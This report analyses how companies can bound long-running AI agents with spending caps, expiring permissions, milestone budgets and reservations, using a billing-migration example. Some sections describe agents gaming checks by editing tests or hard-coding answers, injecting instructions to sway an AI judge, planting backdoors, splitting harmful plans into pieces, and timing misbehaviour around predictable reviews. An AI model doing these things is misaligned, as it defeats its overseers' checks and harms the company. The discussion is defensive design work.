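Spending limits that refill can delay long projects as much as human review does. Digiday cites a Bloomberg report that Apple is limiting its engineers to 200 dollars of AI use a day. Under the same limit, the billing agent could work only ten hours a day and would finish 130 hours after starting, instead of 60. This 70-hour delay is longer than four requests at random hours would cause on average, although it takes none of a reviewer's time. An agent stuck in a loop could still spend 73,000 dollars in a year, so the company would also need a total cap or an end date for the mandate.

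### Prices that rise with each request

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate refilling allowance for permissions, which they call elastic least privilege. Least privilege is the security principle that a user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can lease others for a limited time. Each minute of a lease uses up part of a budget that refills continuously. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all leased permissions.

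Three factors determine the price:

- More powerful permissions cost more. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering a system 9.
- The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and the ability to change or send things outside. With one of these three, the system multiplies the price by 1.5, and with two by 3. It refuses the third at any price.
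- Each recent request makes the next one more expensive. The effect of an earlier request halves after a set time, which is 30 minutes in their example.

This gives an agent a reason not to ask too often, which the effort of asking doesn't give it. The agent can see how many units each option would use before choosing, and how many its unused permissions are using. In one example, an agent repairing a program leases permission to read the code, finds the fault, and only then leases permission to write. It holds write permission for six minutes and uses 93 units. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

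In another example, a malicious instruction makes an agent request access to one private code repository after another. Each request uses more of its budget than the last, and the ninth would exceed what is left. The system combines that request with the next 21 and sends them to the owner as a single request for 22 private repositories, from an agent that was only supposed to summarise reported problems. That would be hard to approve without thinking. But the agent already had access to eight repositories, and it was the ban on the forbidden combination that stopped it from publishing their contents.

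Both examples come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They have not built the system or tested whether agents respond to the prices. They warn that an agent might ignore the prices or save money by leaving its task unfinished.

Long legitimate work would also strain the scheme. In the examples, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. During the production switch, the billing agent needs to write to live customer records, which involves both sensitive data and the power to change outside systems. Write permission would use at least 9 units a minute, so the budget would run out within the first two and a half hours of the ten-hour switch. The agent would also have to renew the permission every 20 minutes, and each renewal would increase the number of units needed for the next. The owner could approve more units, but those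 would expire with the leases they were used for, so a single approval wouldn't last the whole switch. To avoid stopping partway, the company would have to set a larger budget and longer leases before the switch began.

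## How long a permission should last

A longer term means fewer renewals for the agent and the reviewer, but a problem can do damage for longer before anyone checks for it. A simple model shows how a company could balance the two. The model and its figures are an illustration, not a published finding about agents. It applies only to permissions that a person reviews before renewing, such as the billing agent's mandate, not to keys that renew automatically.

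### The cost of renewing and the cost of waiting

Suppose a permission has a term of L running hours and each renewal costs c dollars, so renewals cost c/L dollars an hour. Problems start at random, at an average rate of h per hour. Each does d dollars of damage an hour until the next review, when the reviewer finds it and the company puts it right. A problem is equally likely to start at any point in the term, so on average it lasts L/2 hours and does dL/2 dollars of damage. The total is:

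cost per hour = c/L + hdL/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, hd/2 − c/L², is zero:

best L = √(2c/(hd))

At that term, the company spends exactly as much on renewals as it loses to damage.

For the billing project, let c be 60 dollars, the price of 45 minutes of the reviewer's time. Suppose a problem starts once every 500 running hours on average (h = 1/500) and does 300 dollars of damage an hour. The best term is then 14.1 hours, which costs 8.49 dollars an hour. A one-hour term would cost 60.30 dollars an hour, three times what the agent costs to run, and a single 60-hour term would cost 19 dollars an hour.

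The best term gets longer if the project has to stop and wait for the reviewer. Suppose each renewal delays the project by 15 hours, and each hour of delay costs the company 16 dollars. Then c rises to 300 dollars, the best term rises to 31.6 hours, and the lowest cost rises to 18.97 dollars an hour.

The company doesn't have to set the term to exactly the best length. With c back at 60 dollars, a 12-hour term costs 8.60 dollars an hour and a 15-hour term costs 8.50. Even a term half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25 percent more. The company can therefore move a renewal by a few hours so that it falls during office hours or at the end of a stage.

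### Checkpoint intervals

Computer operators have long used the same formula to decide how often a program should save its work. Young derived it in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, for programs that restart from their last saved copy after a failure. He assumed that failures occur at random at a constant average rate, and found that the best interval between saves is about √(2 × saving time × average time between failures). One IBM computer took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours on average, so its best interval was about 21 minutes.

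The billing model gives the same expression, with c/d in place of the saving time. A problem takes 0.2 hours to do 60 dollars of damage, and √(2 × 0.2 × 500) is again 14.1 hours. But the half-interval represents a different loss in each model. Young's operators notice a failure at once and lose the work done since the last save, whereas the billing company suffers damage from when the problem starts until the next review.

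A closer parallel is the silent error, which corrupts a program's results without stopping it. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, covers programs that run a check before each save. If the check finds an error, the program has to redo everything since the last save, because nobody knows when the error occurred. The billing company might also have to redo everything since the last good review, at 20 dollars an hour. That would shorten the best term only from 14.1 to 13.3 hours, because rerunning the agent costs far less than the damage.

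The formula works only when problems are rare compared with reviews. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, compared it with simulations of a 500-hour computation whose progress took five minutes to save. The formula was accurate when failures averaged 24 hours apart but failed entirely when they averaged 15 minutes apart. With 14.1-hour terms and 500 hours between problems, the billing project is well within the range where the formula works.

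### Reviews that miss the problem

The formula so far applies to a reviewer who always finds the problem. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches it with probability q at each review. The first review comes an average of L/2 hours after the problem starts. The reviewer misses the problem (1 − q)/q times on average, and each miss adds L hours. The problem therefore lasts L(1/q − 1/2) hours on average, which replaces L/2 in the formula. If q is 0.25, the problem lasts 3.5 terms instead of half a term. The best term falls to 5.3 hours, and the cost rises to 22.45 dollars an hour.

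So if reviewers are unreliable, the company should review more often, as long as frequent reviews don't make them even less reliable. That may well happen, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can lower the quality of review.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all problems when reviews are at least 15 hours apart, and this share, q, falls in proportion to the interval when reviews are closer together. A review every 7.5 hours then catches a quarter of problems, and a review every three hours catches a tenth. The table shows the cost per hour in dollars.

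| Term in hours | Reviews in 60 hours | q is always 1 | q is always 0.25 | q falls with frequent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20.90 | 26.30 | 37.10 |
| 5 | 12 | 13.50 | 22.50 | 28.50 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 10.25 | 23.75 | 23.75 |
| 15 | 4 | 8.50 | 35.50 | 17.50 |
| 30 | 2 | 11.00 | 65.00 | 29.00 |

With q fixed at 0.25, the best term in the table is five hours. With q falling, it is 15. If halving the term also halves q, the company pays for twice as many reviews and finds the problem no sooner. (The highest figures assume that an unnoticed problem goes on doing damage after the project ends, as wrong invoices would.)

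The right frequency also depends on how many requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. When Turan doubled that number for his simulated reviewer, the safest share of actions to send for review rose from 64 to 72 percent.

The formula also treats each review as an independent chance to find the problem, which is often too optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal a fault. A reviewer who runs the same generic check at every renewal will probably keep missing the same problem. In that case, changing what the reviewer checks would help more than shortening the term.

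Cheap automated checks may be a better use of money. Suppose a program could compare a sample of invoices for two dollars and also catch a quarter of problems. Running it about once an hour would lower the cost to 4.10 dollars an hour. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues likewise conclude that imperfect checks are worth having, and their rule of thumb is to prefer those with the most accuracy for their cost. But a program misses the same kinds of problems even more consistently than a person does, so the company would still need an occasional review of a different kind.

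### Sudden damage and changing risks

Some damage happens all at once. If each problem in the billing project also destroyed 5,000 dollars' worth of records the moment it started, the cost would rise by 10 dollars an hour however long the permission lasted. The best term would still be 14.1 hours. Expiry would not reduce the larger part of the loss, so the project would also need a limit on deletions.

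Other damage starts small and grows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "contamination", in which an agent keeps a wrong result and builds on it. A mistake in the billing agent's map, for example, affects more programs with each hour of code conversion. If the hourly damage grows in proportion to the time since the problem started, doubling the best term raises total losses by about 67 percent, instead of 25 percent. A company that expects this kind of damage should err toward a shorter term.

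The rate h is hard to know for a new system. A guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the term by only a factor of two and adds 25 percent to the cost, but a company with little experience could be wrong by much more. Even if problems started every 20 hours on average, a 60-hour project would have a 5 percent chance of finishing without one. At that rate, the best term would be 2.8 hours.

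When operators don't know how often a computer fails, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest starting with an arbitrary interval between saves, shortening it if a failure comes before the first save, and lengthening it after several intervals without a failure. This method is riskier for setting how long an agent's permission lasts, because a crash is obvious but reviewers can miss problems with an agent's work. The company would then see a clean record and lengthen the term when it should shorten it.

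The rate may also change during a project. Young admitted that failures tend to cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that many computers fail most often early on, so the intervals should get longer. An agent might also fail most often early on if it misunderstands its instructions, but accumulated mistakes could equally make its later work less reliable. Risk depends on the task too, because an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake in an hour spent waiting for a test than in an hour spent changing live records.

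Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, assign each step of a task its own chance of success. Their method works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimise the user's expected time, including the time to locate an error and redo the work after it. In one five-step example, a user who has confirmed the first step should check again after steps two, three and five.

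In a test of the method, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished 13.54 percent faster with intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. The method counts the user's time but not damage, and it assumes that a user who checks will find any error. In an earlier trial, eight people missed an existing error in five of 40 attempts.

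The effort of reviewing can also justify uneven gaps between reviews. In the billing model, every review costs 60 dollars. Adding a charge for each hour of new work reviewed wouldn't change the best term, because the total of those charges would be the same however the company divided the project. But if the reviewer has to reread everything produced so far, later reviews cost more. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a method for scheduling a fixed number of reviews in such cases, and recommends earlier reviews when long drafts are hard to check.

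An agent that misbehaves deliberately could exploit a predictable schedule. If it starts right after a renewal, it has the whole term before the next review, instead of half the term on average. This doubles the damage part of the cost, cuts the best term to ten hours and raises the lowest cost to 12 dollars an hour. Reviews at random times would stop the agent from choosing a safe moment, but some gaps would be long, so an accidental problem would last longer on average than under a fixed schedule with the same number of reviews. If the agent can also hide its work before each review, q may be close to zero, and then no term is short enough to limit the damage.

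### Leases

Expiring permissions can also keep a crashed holder from blocking others indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed them for workstations that kept temporary copies of files from a central server. A lease "gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period of time". While a workstation's lease on a file is running, the server won't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed and can't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

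A short term reduces this wait and also what Gray and Cheriton call false sharing, in which a workstation that has stopped using a file still holds up others. A long term saves renewal messages, but the saving soon levels off. A workstation that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds contacts the server only once in every 1 + Rt reads. On their system, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease meant one request for every 9.6 reads and cut these requests by about 90 percent. The server's total load was then only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired.

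The ten-second file lease is no guide to how long the billing agent's mandate should last, because renewing it took milliseconds and no human judgement, and it protected against a holder that had disappeared, not one that was doing the wrong thing. A lease fits better if the billing agent has the sole right to write to the new database during the production switch. If the agent crashes, another can take over once the lease ends. To prevent both from writing at once, the database has to refuse late writes by its own clock, since a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease that the server considers expired, as Gray and Cheriton warn.

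They also propose different lease terms for different files. A file that many users change might get no lease. For commands and program libraries, which many workstations read and few people change, the server could renew everyone's lease at once. To change such a file, the server would leave it out of the next renewal and wait for the existing leases to expire. Similarly, a company can withdraw an agent's permission by not renewing it, even when it can't reach the agent.

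### Standing and just-in-time permissions

The billing agent's permissions should also have different terms. If a problem during mapping wastes only the 20 dollars an hour that the agent costs, the formula gives a term of 54.8 hours, far longer than the mapping takes. The term falls to 4.5 hours if permission to change live customer records could lead to 3,000 dollars of damage an hour. That is less than half the time the production switch takes.

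But the model omits the risk that the permission could expire during the switch and leave the company unable to bill anyone. A ten-hour term covering the whole switch would cost 36 dollars an hour instead of 26.83, or about 92 dollars more in total, which is a small amount to pay to avoid stopping halfway. The company would need to make the term somewhat longer in case the switch runs late.

The timing of a permission can matter more than how often the company renews it. A standing permission stays in force even when the agent isn't using it, while a just-in-time permission lasts only for the task that requires it. Suppose problems start at the same rate in every stage, and only the permission to change live records lets them do serious harm. If the agent held that permission for all 60 hours, with a review every 4.5 hours, it would cost about $1,610. If the agent held it only for the ten-hour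 switch, with a review before and after, it would cost $420.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, similarly recommends giving agents standing permissions for low-stakes, reversible tasks and just-in-time permissions for high-stakes ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that standing permissions suit agents poorly because nobody knows in advance which tools a task will require. In a just-in-time system, the agent proposes a specific action and receives a credential only if its authority and the company's rules allow that action. The agent already needs a credential to prove its identity before it can ask, so it is given one that identifies it but doesn't authorise any action. A harder problem is that systems have no widely shared way to record the purpose a person approved. The billing database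 could check whether the agent may write to a table, but it couldn't easily check whether the write serves the migration.

Many existing permissions are far broader than the work requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than necessary. They also cite a test of 11 language models, six of which chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. Expiry could remove much of this excess, but few designs include it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them during use or let them lapse with age.

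Ending a permission promptly doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the billing agent reads customers' payment details in the first hour, those details may stay in its working record for the other 59, even after its read permission expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the system treat an agent as exposed to sensitive data until its whole working record is gone.

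## Releasing a budget by milestones

Milestone release ties funding to results, whereas an expiry date arrives whether or not the agent has produced anything. If one part of the project passes its check, the company releases the money for the next. If that part fails, or the money runs out before it passes, the agent stops until somebody decides what to do.

In the billing project, the parts could match the four stages. The amounts are the same invented costs as before.

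| Part | Dollars | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 200 | A list of every table and every program that uses it | Compare the list with the old database's own catalogue and access logs |
| Code conversion | 500 | Every listed program works with the new database | Run tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| Rehearsal | 300 | Test invoices match the old ones for every customer | Compare them with a separate program |
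| Production switch | 200 | Live totals agree and the first real invoices are correct | Compare the totals and review a sample of invoices |

A client can often pay a human contractor after accepting the work. But an agent spends money as it works, so the company has to release each part of the budget before it can see the result. The check on the map protects the 500 dollars for code conversion but can't recover the 200 dollars already spent. The check after the switch protects no money and comes too late to prevent damage to live records.

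### An overrun in the second part

Suppose code conversion costs 1,000 dollars instead of 500. An agent with a single cap of 1,200 dollars would finish the map and the conversion but have nothing left for the rehearsal and the switch. With milestone release, it would stop at 700 dollars, halfway through the conversion, and the company would learn of the problem 25 running hours earlier, with 500 dollars unspent.

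The value of the early stop depends on whether it changes the company's decision. If the conversion costs C dollars, the whole project costs 700 + C, so the company still has C dollars to pay at the 700-dollar stop and C − 500 at the 1,200-dollar cap. The table assumes that the new database is worth 1,500 dollars and that the company continues whenever the remaining cost is lower than that.

| Cost of conversion | Decision at 700 dollars | Decision at 1,200 dollars | Saved by the early stop |
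|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Continue | Continue | 0 |
| 1,800 | Stop | Continue | 300 |
| 2,500 | Stop | Stop | 500 |

In the 1,000-dollar case, the company continues either way and loses 200 dollars overall, but the early stop gives it time to look for a cheaper plan, such as leaving rarely used programs on the old database. The middle row shows the soft budget constraint again, but at 700 dollars the company can still refuse.

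Splitting the budget also interrupts more sound projects. Suppose each stage's cost follows a bell curve, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the expected cost, and the company budgets 25 percent more than it expects each stage to cost. A single cap of 1,500 dollars would then interrupt about 6 percent of sound projects. Four separate parts with the same margin would interrupt about 60 percent at least once, because money saved on one stage couldn't cover an overrun on another. If unspent money carried forward, the figure would be about 30 percent. Each interruption requires another decision and may leave the agent waiting for a reviewer. Carrying money forward avoids many of these interruptions, but it also lets an agent save up for something outside its task.

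### Google DeepMind's framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* makes the most detailed case for dividing work this way. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a person or agent delegates a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. In the billing project, "convert the code" would become several hundred smaller tasks, one for each program and its tests.

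Before assigning the work, the delegator compares several ways of dividing it and estimates the cost, duration and chance of success of each. It keeps the alternatives in case circumstances change. The agreement then sets resource limits and the frequency of progress reports. It also gives the party doing the work compensation if the delegator cancels and the right to renegotiate after unforeseen events.

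Compensation makes sense for a human worker or another company's agent. A company running its own agent has nobody to compensate, but it could still use cancellation terms to specify what the agent must leave behind, such as handover notes and a working billing system.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents will often need more than their budgets allow, because precise estimates are hard in complex environments. An overrun, a request for more resources or a failed check should each prompt the delegator to reconsider the plan. The system may reassign reversible work automatically, but if the work is irreversible and important, it must terminate it at once or refer it to a person. For the production switch, referral is much safer, because stopping halfway could leave the company unable to bill anyone.

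The paper calls the extra work and computing time this process requires "delegation overhead". It includes negotiating and writing the agreement, verifying the results, and the computing time the delegator spends on its decisions. The paper recommends skipping the process for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, where the overhead could exceed the value of the work. It doesn't give a threshold, but a simple calculation gives an idea.

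Suppose a check costs k dollars, a result is faulty with probability p, and the check catches a fault with probability q. If catching the fault saves the N dollars that the agent would have wasted on the next part, the check pays for itself when:

p × q × N > k

When one result in ten is faulty, a 70-dollar human review costs more than it saves on any part of the billing project, much as it did for extension requests. A two-dollar automated check that catches a quarter of the faults saves money when the next part costs more than 80 dollars. So the company should automate the checks on the map and the converted code, and keep the human review for the rehearsal, the last check before the switch.

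The framework is a proposal without experiments, so there is no evidence from it that agents working under such agreements finish more projects or do less harm. In *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to pause an agent after it has made its plan, after it has gathered information and after each major phase. At each pause, they should compare its progress with a specification written before the start, then continue, change or end the work. They should also save its state throughout. AWS gives no measurements either, and it recommends its own products for each step.

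AWS also suggests that customers loosen specifications if agents always pass their checks, which could be premature. Even if one result in eleven were faulty and the check caught every fault, a company would see 30 passes in a row about 6 percent of the time. If the check missed most faults, this would happen far more often. Before loosening a specification, a company should try the check on a known error, just as it can test its reviewers.

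### Staged venture finance

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, have long released money this way. They usually can't tell at the start which companies will succeed, so they invest enough for a company to reach the next stage and then decide whether to put in more. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, name staged financing among the investors' main tools for governing companies.

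Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested when investors make the most use of staged funding. He reasoned that they should watch a company more closely when its managers could more easily waste money or pursue their own aims. He expected this risk to be greater when a company has few physical assets, when its value depends heavily on future growth, and when its assets would be of little use to anyone else.

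Gompers compared the pattern of investment in a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies with the characteristics of each company's industry. Investors monitored more often in industries with a smaller share of physical assets, more spending on research, and a higher market value relative to book value. They also concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, which outsiders know least about.

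These results show where investors use staging but not whether it works, because no one randomly assigned companies to receive their money in stages or all at once. Frequent funding rounds are also hard to interpret, since a company may raise money often because it reaches its goals quickly.

Gompers's reasoning about assets carries over well to software agents. Half-converted billing code is worth almost nothing to anyone else, and little to the company unless somebody finishes it. If the project bought general-purpose computers instead, the company could use them elsewhere if the project failed. So code conversion is a good place for extra checks, as long as they use few resources.

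Other features of venture finance don't carry over:

- Founders usually own part of the company and lose money if investors withdraw. An agent has no such stake, so the prospect of losing the next part won't necessarily make it more careful.
- Founders know things that investors can't easily find out. An agent's log can give the company a nearly complete record of its actions, if the company keeps the log out of the agent's reach and has the time to read it.
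- Venture investors can afford to abandon many companies because a few large successes pay for the rest. The billing company needs one working database, and a brilliant migration is worth little more to it than an adequate one.

The investors' approach fits better when a company can try several methods at once. The billing company could give four agents 50 dollars each to convert the same ten programs in different ways, then fund the one whose programs pass the most tests. It would spend 200 dollars and learn something about the cost of converting the remaining programs before committing to a method.

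### Work that has no honest milestones

Some work is hard to divide into results defined in advance. Suppose the rehearsal produces wrong invoices for 40 customers and nobody knows why. The agent might find the cause in ten minutes, or only after ruling out twenty explanations. A milestone such as "fix half the invoices by Tuesday" would be a guess, and it could push the agent towards correcting individual invoices instead of finding the common cause.

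Tomašev and colleagues partly concede this. They describe open-ended research as hard to verify and say it needs either workers the delegator trusts or expensive supervision. In very uncertain conditions, they prefer that people intervene when a problem arises rather than at checkpoints fixed in advance. Their rule of dividing work until somebody can verify each piece is therefore of limited use for research. An agent can divide an investigation into tests of separate explanations, and a program can check that it ran each test properly, but the hard part is choosing which explanations to test.

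The best-known evidence comes from medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, a public agency. The Howard Hughes institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its scientists great freedom to experiment. National Institutes of Health grants have shorter review cycles and results defined in advance, and they are hard to renew after a failure.

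The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them directly with other scientists would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead chose similarly accomplished scientists with public grants, weighted that group to resemble the Howard Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new ideas.

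Weighting can't remove every difference, since the institute may have recognised promise that didn't show in earlier publications. The two kinds of funding also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from the absence of fixed results rather than from the longer term or the greater freedom.

The study gives some reason to be wary of strict milestones when agents do exploratory work. If the next part of the budget depends on a visible success, the safe choice is a method that is certain to produce something. But the scientists were planning careers over many years, and an agent has no career to protect. Its response to milestones depends on its training and instructions, and we don't know whether they would make it more cautious in the same way. Howard Hughes was also paying for discoveries, whereas most of the billing project is routine work with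 a known goal, where a company loses less by insisting on results.

A milestone can also be a negative result. The company could release more money for a report that rules out three possible causes of the wrong invoices, with tests that another program can rerun. It could also give the agent a fixed 100 dollars to investigate on a test copy of the database, where mistakes do little harm, without requiring an intermediate result. Failure would then cost at most about 100 dollars, and the company could keep strict checks on access to the live database.

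### Working to the check

An agent may aim to pass the check instead of doing the job. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits loopholes in a measure of success and defeats the measure's purpose. They don't report how often it happens. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to fool their scorer are a severe example.

The billing agent could pass its own milestones in similar ways. It could edit a program's tests until they succeed, or write code that recognises the test data and returns the expected answers. It could also copy the old invoices to make the rehearsal ones match. The company can prevent the simplest of these tricks by running the checks itself, on data the agent hasn't seen and can't alter. It should also be careful about using another AI model as the judge, because Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious worker could manipulate such a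 judge by placing instructions in its output. Such instructions have no effect on a program that compares invoice totals.

A measure of progress can mislead even when the agent is honest. Suppose the old system has 400 programs, of which 360 take three minutes each to convert and 40 take 48 minutes each. The whole conversion takes 50 hours and costs 1,000 dollars. If the agent starts with the quick programs, it will have finished 368 programs, or 92 percent, when it reaches the 25-hour limit. A reviewer might conclude that two more hours will be enough, when the work is only half done. Converting the programs in random order would give a much better estimate.

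Tomašev and colleagues point out a related trick, in which an agent improves its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Strict milestones can also create pressure to cheat. If the old system rounded some invoices incorrectly, a correct new system can't match them. An agent that must match every invoice would have to reproduce the error or falsify the comparison. It would be in much the same position as the Hugging Face agents with impossible tasks.

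The company should therefore let the agent challenge a milestone and consider releasing money when the agent honestly explains a failure. Tomašev and colleagues propose renegotiation terms that could allow this, although they warn that agents may be reluctant to question an instruction because training has made them compliant. It would help to tell the agent explicitly that "this can't be done, for this reason" is an acceptable result.

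### Harm that appears after the check

Passing a check shows that one part of the work met its stated standard, but it reveals little about preparations whose purpose becomes clear only later. For example, the billing agent could convert every program correctly and also add a hidden way into the customer records. Tomašev and colleagues call this a backdoor and note that it can be harder to detect than poor work because the finished product still works.

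Dividing the project may make this problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues observe that malicious intent is hard to detect in isolated tasks, because it may become apparent only when somebody combines the results. Someone could deliberately break a harmful plan into harmless-looking pieces. Dividing the billing agent's code into separate programs makes it easy to test, but it also makes it harder for any one check to reveal what the programs do together.

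Ordinary errors can stay hidden too. If some customers pay once a year, the company may not see a mistake in their invoices until months after the switch. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving the delegator a period to dispute a result, and lowering the agent's reputation if an error is found after that period. The lower reputation could help the company decide how much to trust the agent with its next project, but it wouldn't correct the invoices, and by then the company might be using a different model.

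A reviewer can reduce these risks by looking at the project as a whole before releasing the money for a dangerous part. Before the production switch, the reviewer would examine how the converted programs work together, which systems they contact, and whether the rehearsal invoices match. The company could also use a program to list every credential, data copy and scheduled job the agent has created, and remove whatever the switch doesn't require. This would leave the agent with less material from earlier stages that it could misuse, but it wouldn't uncover a backdoor in the converted code.

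## Reserved and escrowed resources, and the three remedies compared

Even when a budget is divided into milestones, one expensive request can take the agent past its limit, and a manager can spend the money meant for later stages on something else. Reservation deals with the first problem by setting money aside for each request, and escrow deals with the second by having someone else hold the later funds. A reservation usually lasts seconds or minutes and ends automatically. An escrow can last for weeks, and a person or program has to judge whether the project has met the condition for releasing the money.

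### Setting aside the most a step could cost

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives developers sample code for reservation. Before each request to the model, the code does the following:

1. It counts the tokens in the request.
2. It prices them at the highest rate that could apply and adds the price of the longest reply it will allow.
3. It adds this amount to what the run has already spent or set aside. If the total exceeds the budget, it stops without sending the request.
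4. Otherwise, it sets the amount aside and sends the request.
5. When the reply arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

OpenAI's example, which uses made-up prices, gives a customer's support ticket a budget of 2 cents. The request has 1,200 tokens, and the reply can have up to 250. At 8 dollars per million tokens for the most expensive kind of input and 20 dollars per million for output, the request could cost up to 1.46 cents. It actually costs 1 cent, which leaves 1 cent. A second request could also cost 1.46 cents, so the code stops there, even though a second request that also cost 1 cent would have fit the budget exactly.

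Half of this budget goes unused because the budget is so small. With 1,200 dollars, the same rule might leave only a dollar unspent. In return, requests in progress can't push spending past the cap, as long as the estimate is the true maximum. But OpenAI's code covers only the model's tokens, so separate charges for web searches or storage could still take a project over budget.

When little budget is left, *Concordat*, a software library for agents, instead lowers its limit on reply length to fit the remaining tokens (*Concordat*, 2026). That can help when enough tokens remain for a useful answer, but in OpenAI's example, the remaining cent would cover the input and a reply of only 20 tokens.

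A broken connection is a bigger problem for long projects. If OpenAI's code can't confirm what a request cost, it ends the run permanently and keeps the money reserved, because the provider may still finish the request and charge for it. That is reasonable for a support ticket but not for a billing project in its fiftieth hour. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that charges such a request at its maximum if no better measurement is available. The system returns the whole reservation only when it can confirm that the request never started. A long project could then continue after losing at most one reservation.

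### The price of reserving in parallel

Reservation ties up money that the agent probably won't spend. Suppose an agent sends ten requests at once, each reserving 0.50 dollars and using 0.18. The agent needs 5.00 dollars to start them all together, although they cost only 1.80 in total. With a budget of 3.00 dollars, only six requests could start immediately. Three more could start after those finished, and the last would have to wait for a third round.

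The gap between reserved and actual cost can widen as a project gets longer. Suppose the billing agent's record has reached 100,000 tokens, of which 98,000 qualify for the discount on text the model has recently read. At OpenAI's hypothetical prices, a request with a reply limit of 10,000 tokens would reserve $1.00, because the discount may have lapsed by the time the request arrives. If the discount still applied and the reply took 1,000 tokens, the request would cost about $0.23.

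Setting a realistic limit on reply length reduces the waste. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* says that when a request to Bedrock, its service for renting language models, starts, AWS subtracts the input tokens and the longest allowed reply from the customer's per-minute quota. It later restores what the request didn't use. An answer to the forum question *why is max tokens a required param in bedrock converse api* says that a request without a stated limit reserves the model's maximum, which is 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. The answer calls this the most common cause of unexpected refusals but gives no figures.

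With an illustrative quota of one million tokens a minute and 10,000 input tokens per request, 13 requests could run at once if each reserved 64,000 tokens for its reply. Lowering the reply limit to 2,000 tokens would raise that number to 83.

Some services can also enforce a quota partway through a reply. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a Bedrock endpoint that cuts off the model's output when the per-minute output quota runs out. This enforces the limit more strictly but leaves the agent with an unfinished reply.

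### Shared pots

Caps on individual helpers or rounds don't limit a project's total spending if the agent can keep starting new ones. Docker's *Budget* therefore lets several agents draw on one shared pool of money, so adding helpers doesn't increase the total available.

Docker's limits have gaps that matter for long work. The budget resets with each new session. A model without a known price counts as free, so a company that runs its own model has to enter a price or its spending cap will never take effect. Docker checks the budget only between turns, and after a stop, someone has to edit the settings to raise the limit.

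A shared pot requires the system to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. *Token Budgets*, which catalogues 63 budget overruns, includes a test with three agents working in parallel. In most versions of the test, *Token Budgets* (2026) gives the estimated maximum for each agent's request as 31 units and the actual cost as 23. The results of sharing 60 units follow from those figures:

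- If all three agents check the balance before any of them records its spending, each finds enough money. Together they spend 69 units.
- If each agent reserves 31 units as it checks, only one can start. A second can follow when the first has returned its unused units, but the third can't, because the first two have spent 46.
- If the system divides the 60 units equally, each agent gets 20 and none can start.

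When 100 units were divided equally, each of the three agents got about 33, and all of them finished, using 69 in total. Equal shares therefore required a total budget of at least 93 units for 69 units of work. But with a shared budget, one agent stuck in a loop can use up everything. Docker lets developers combine the two approaches by giving an agent its own budget under a cap on the whole run.

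### Dividing a budget among agents

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan propose a compromise between separate shares and a shared pool. The main agent can divide its budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the helpers request, up to a ceiling. It holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent. When a helper finishes, its unused budget joins the reserve in a pool that other helpers can draw on.

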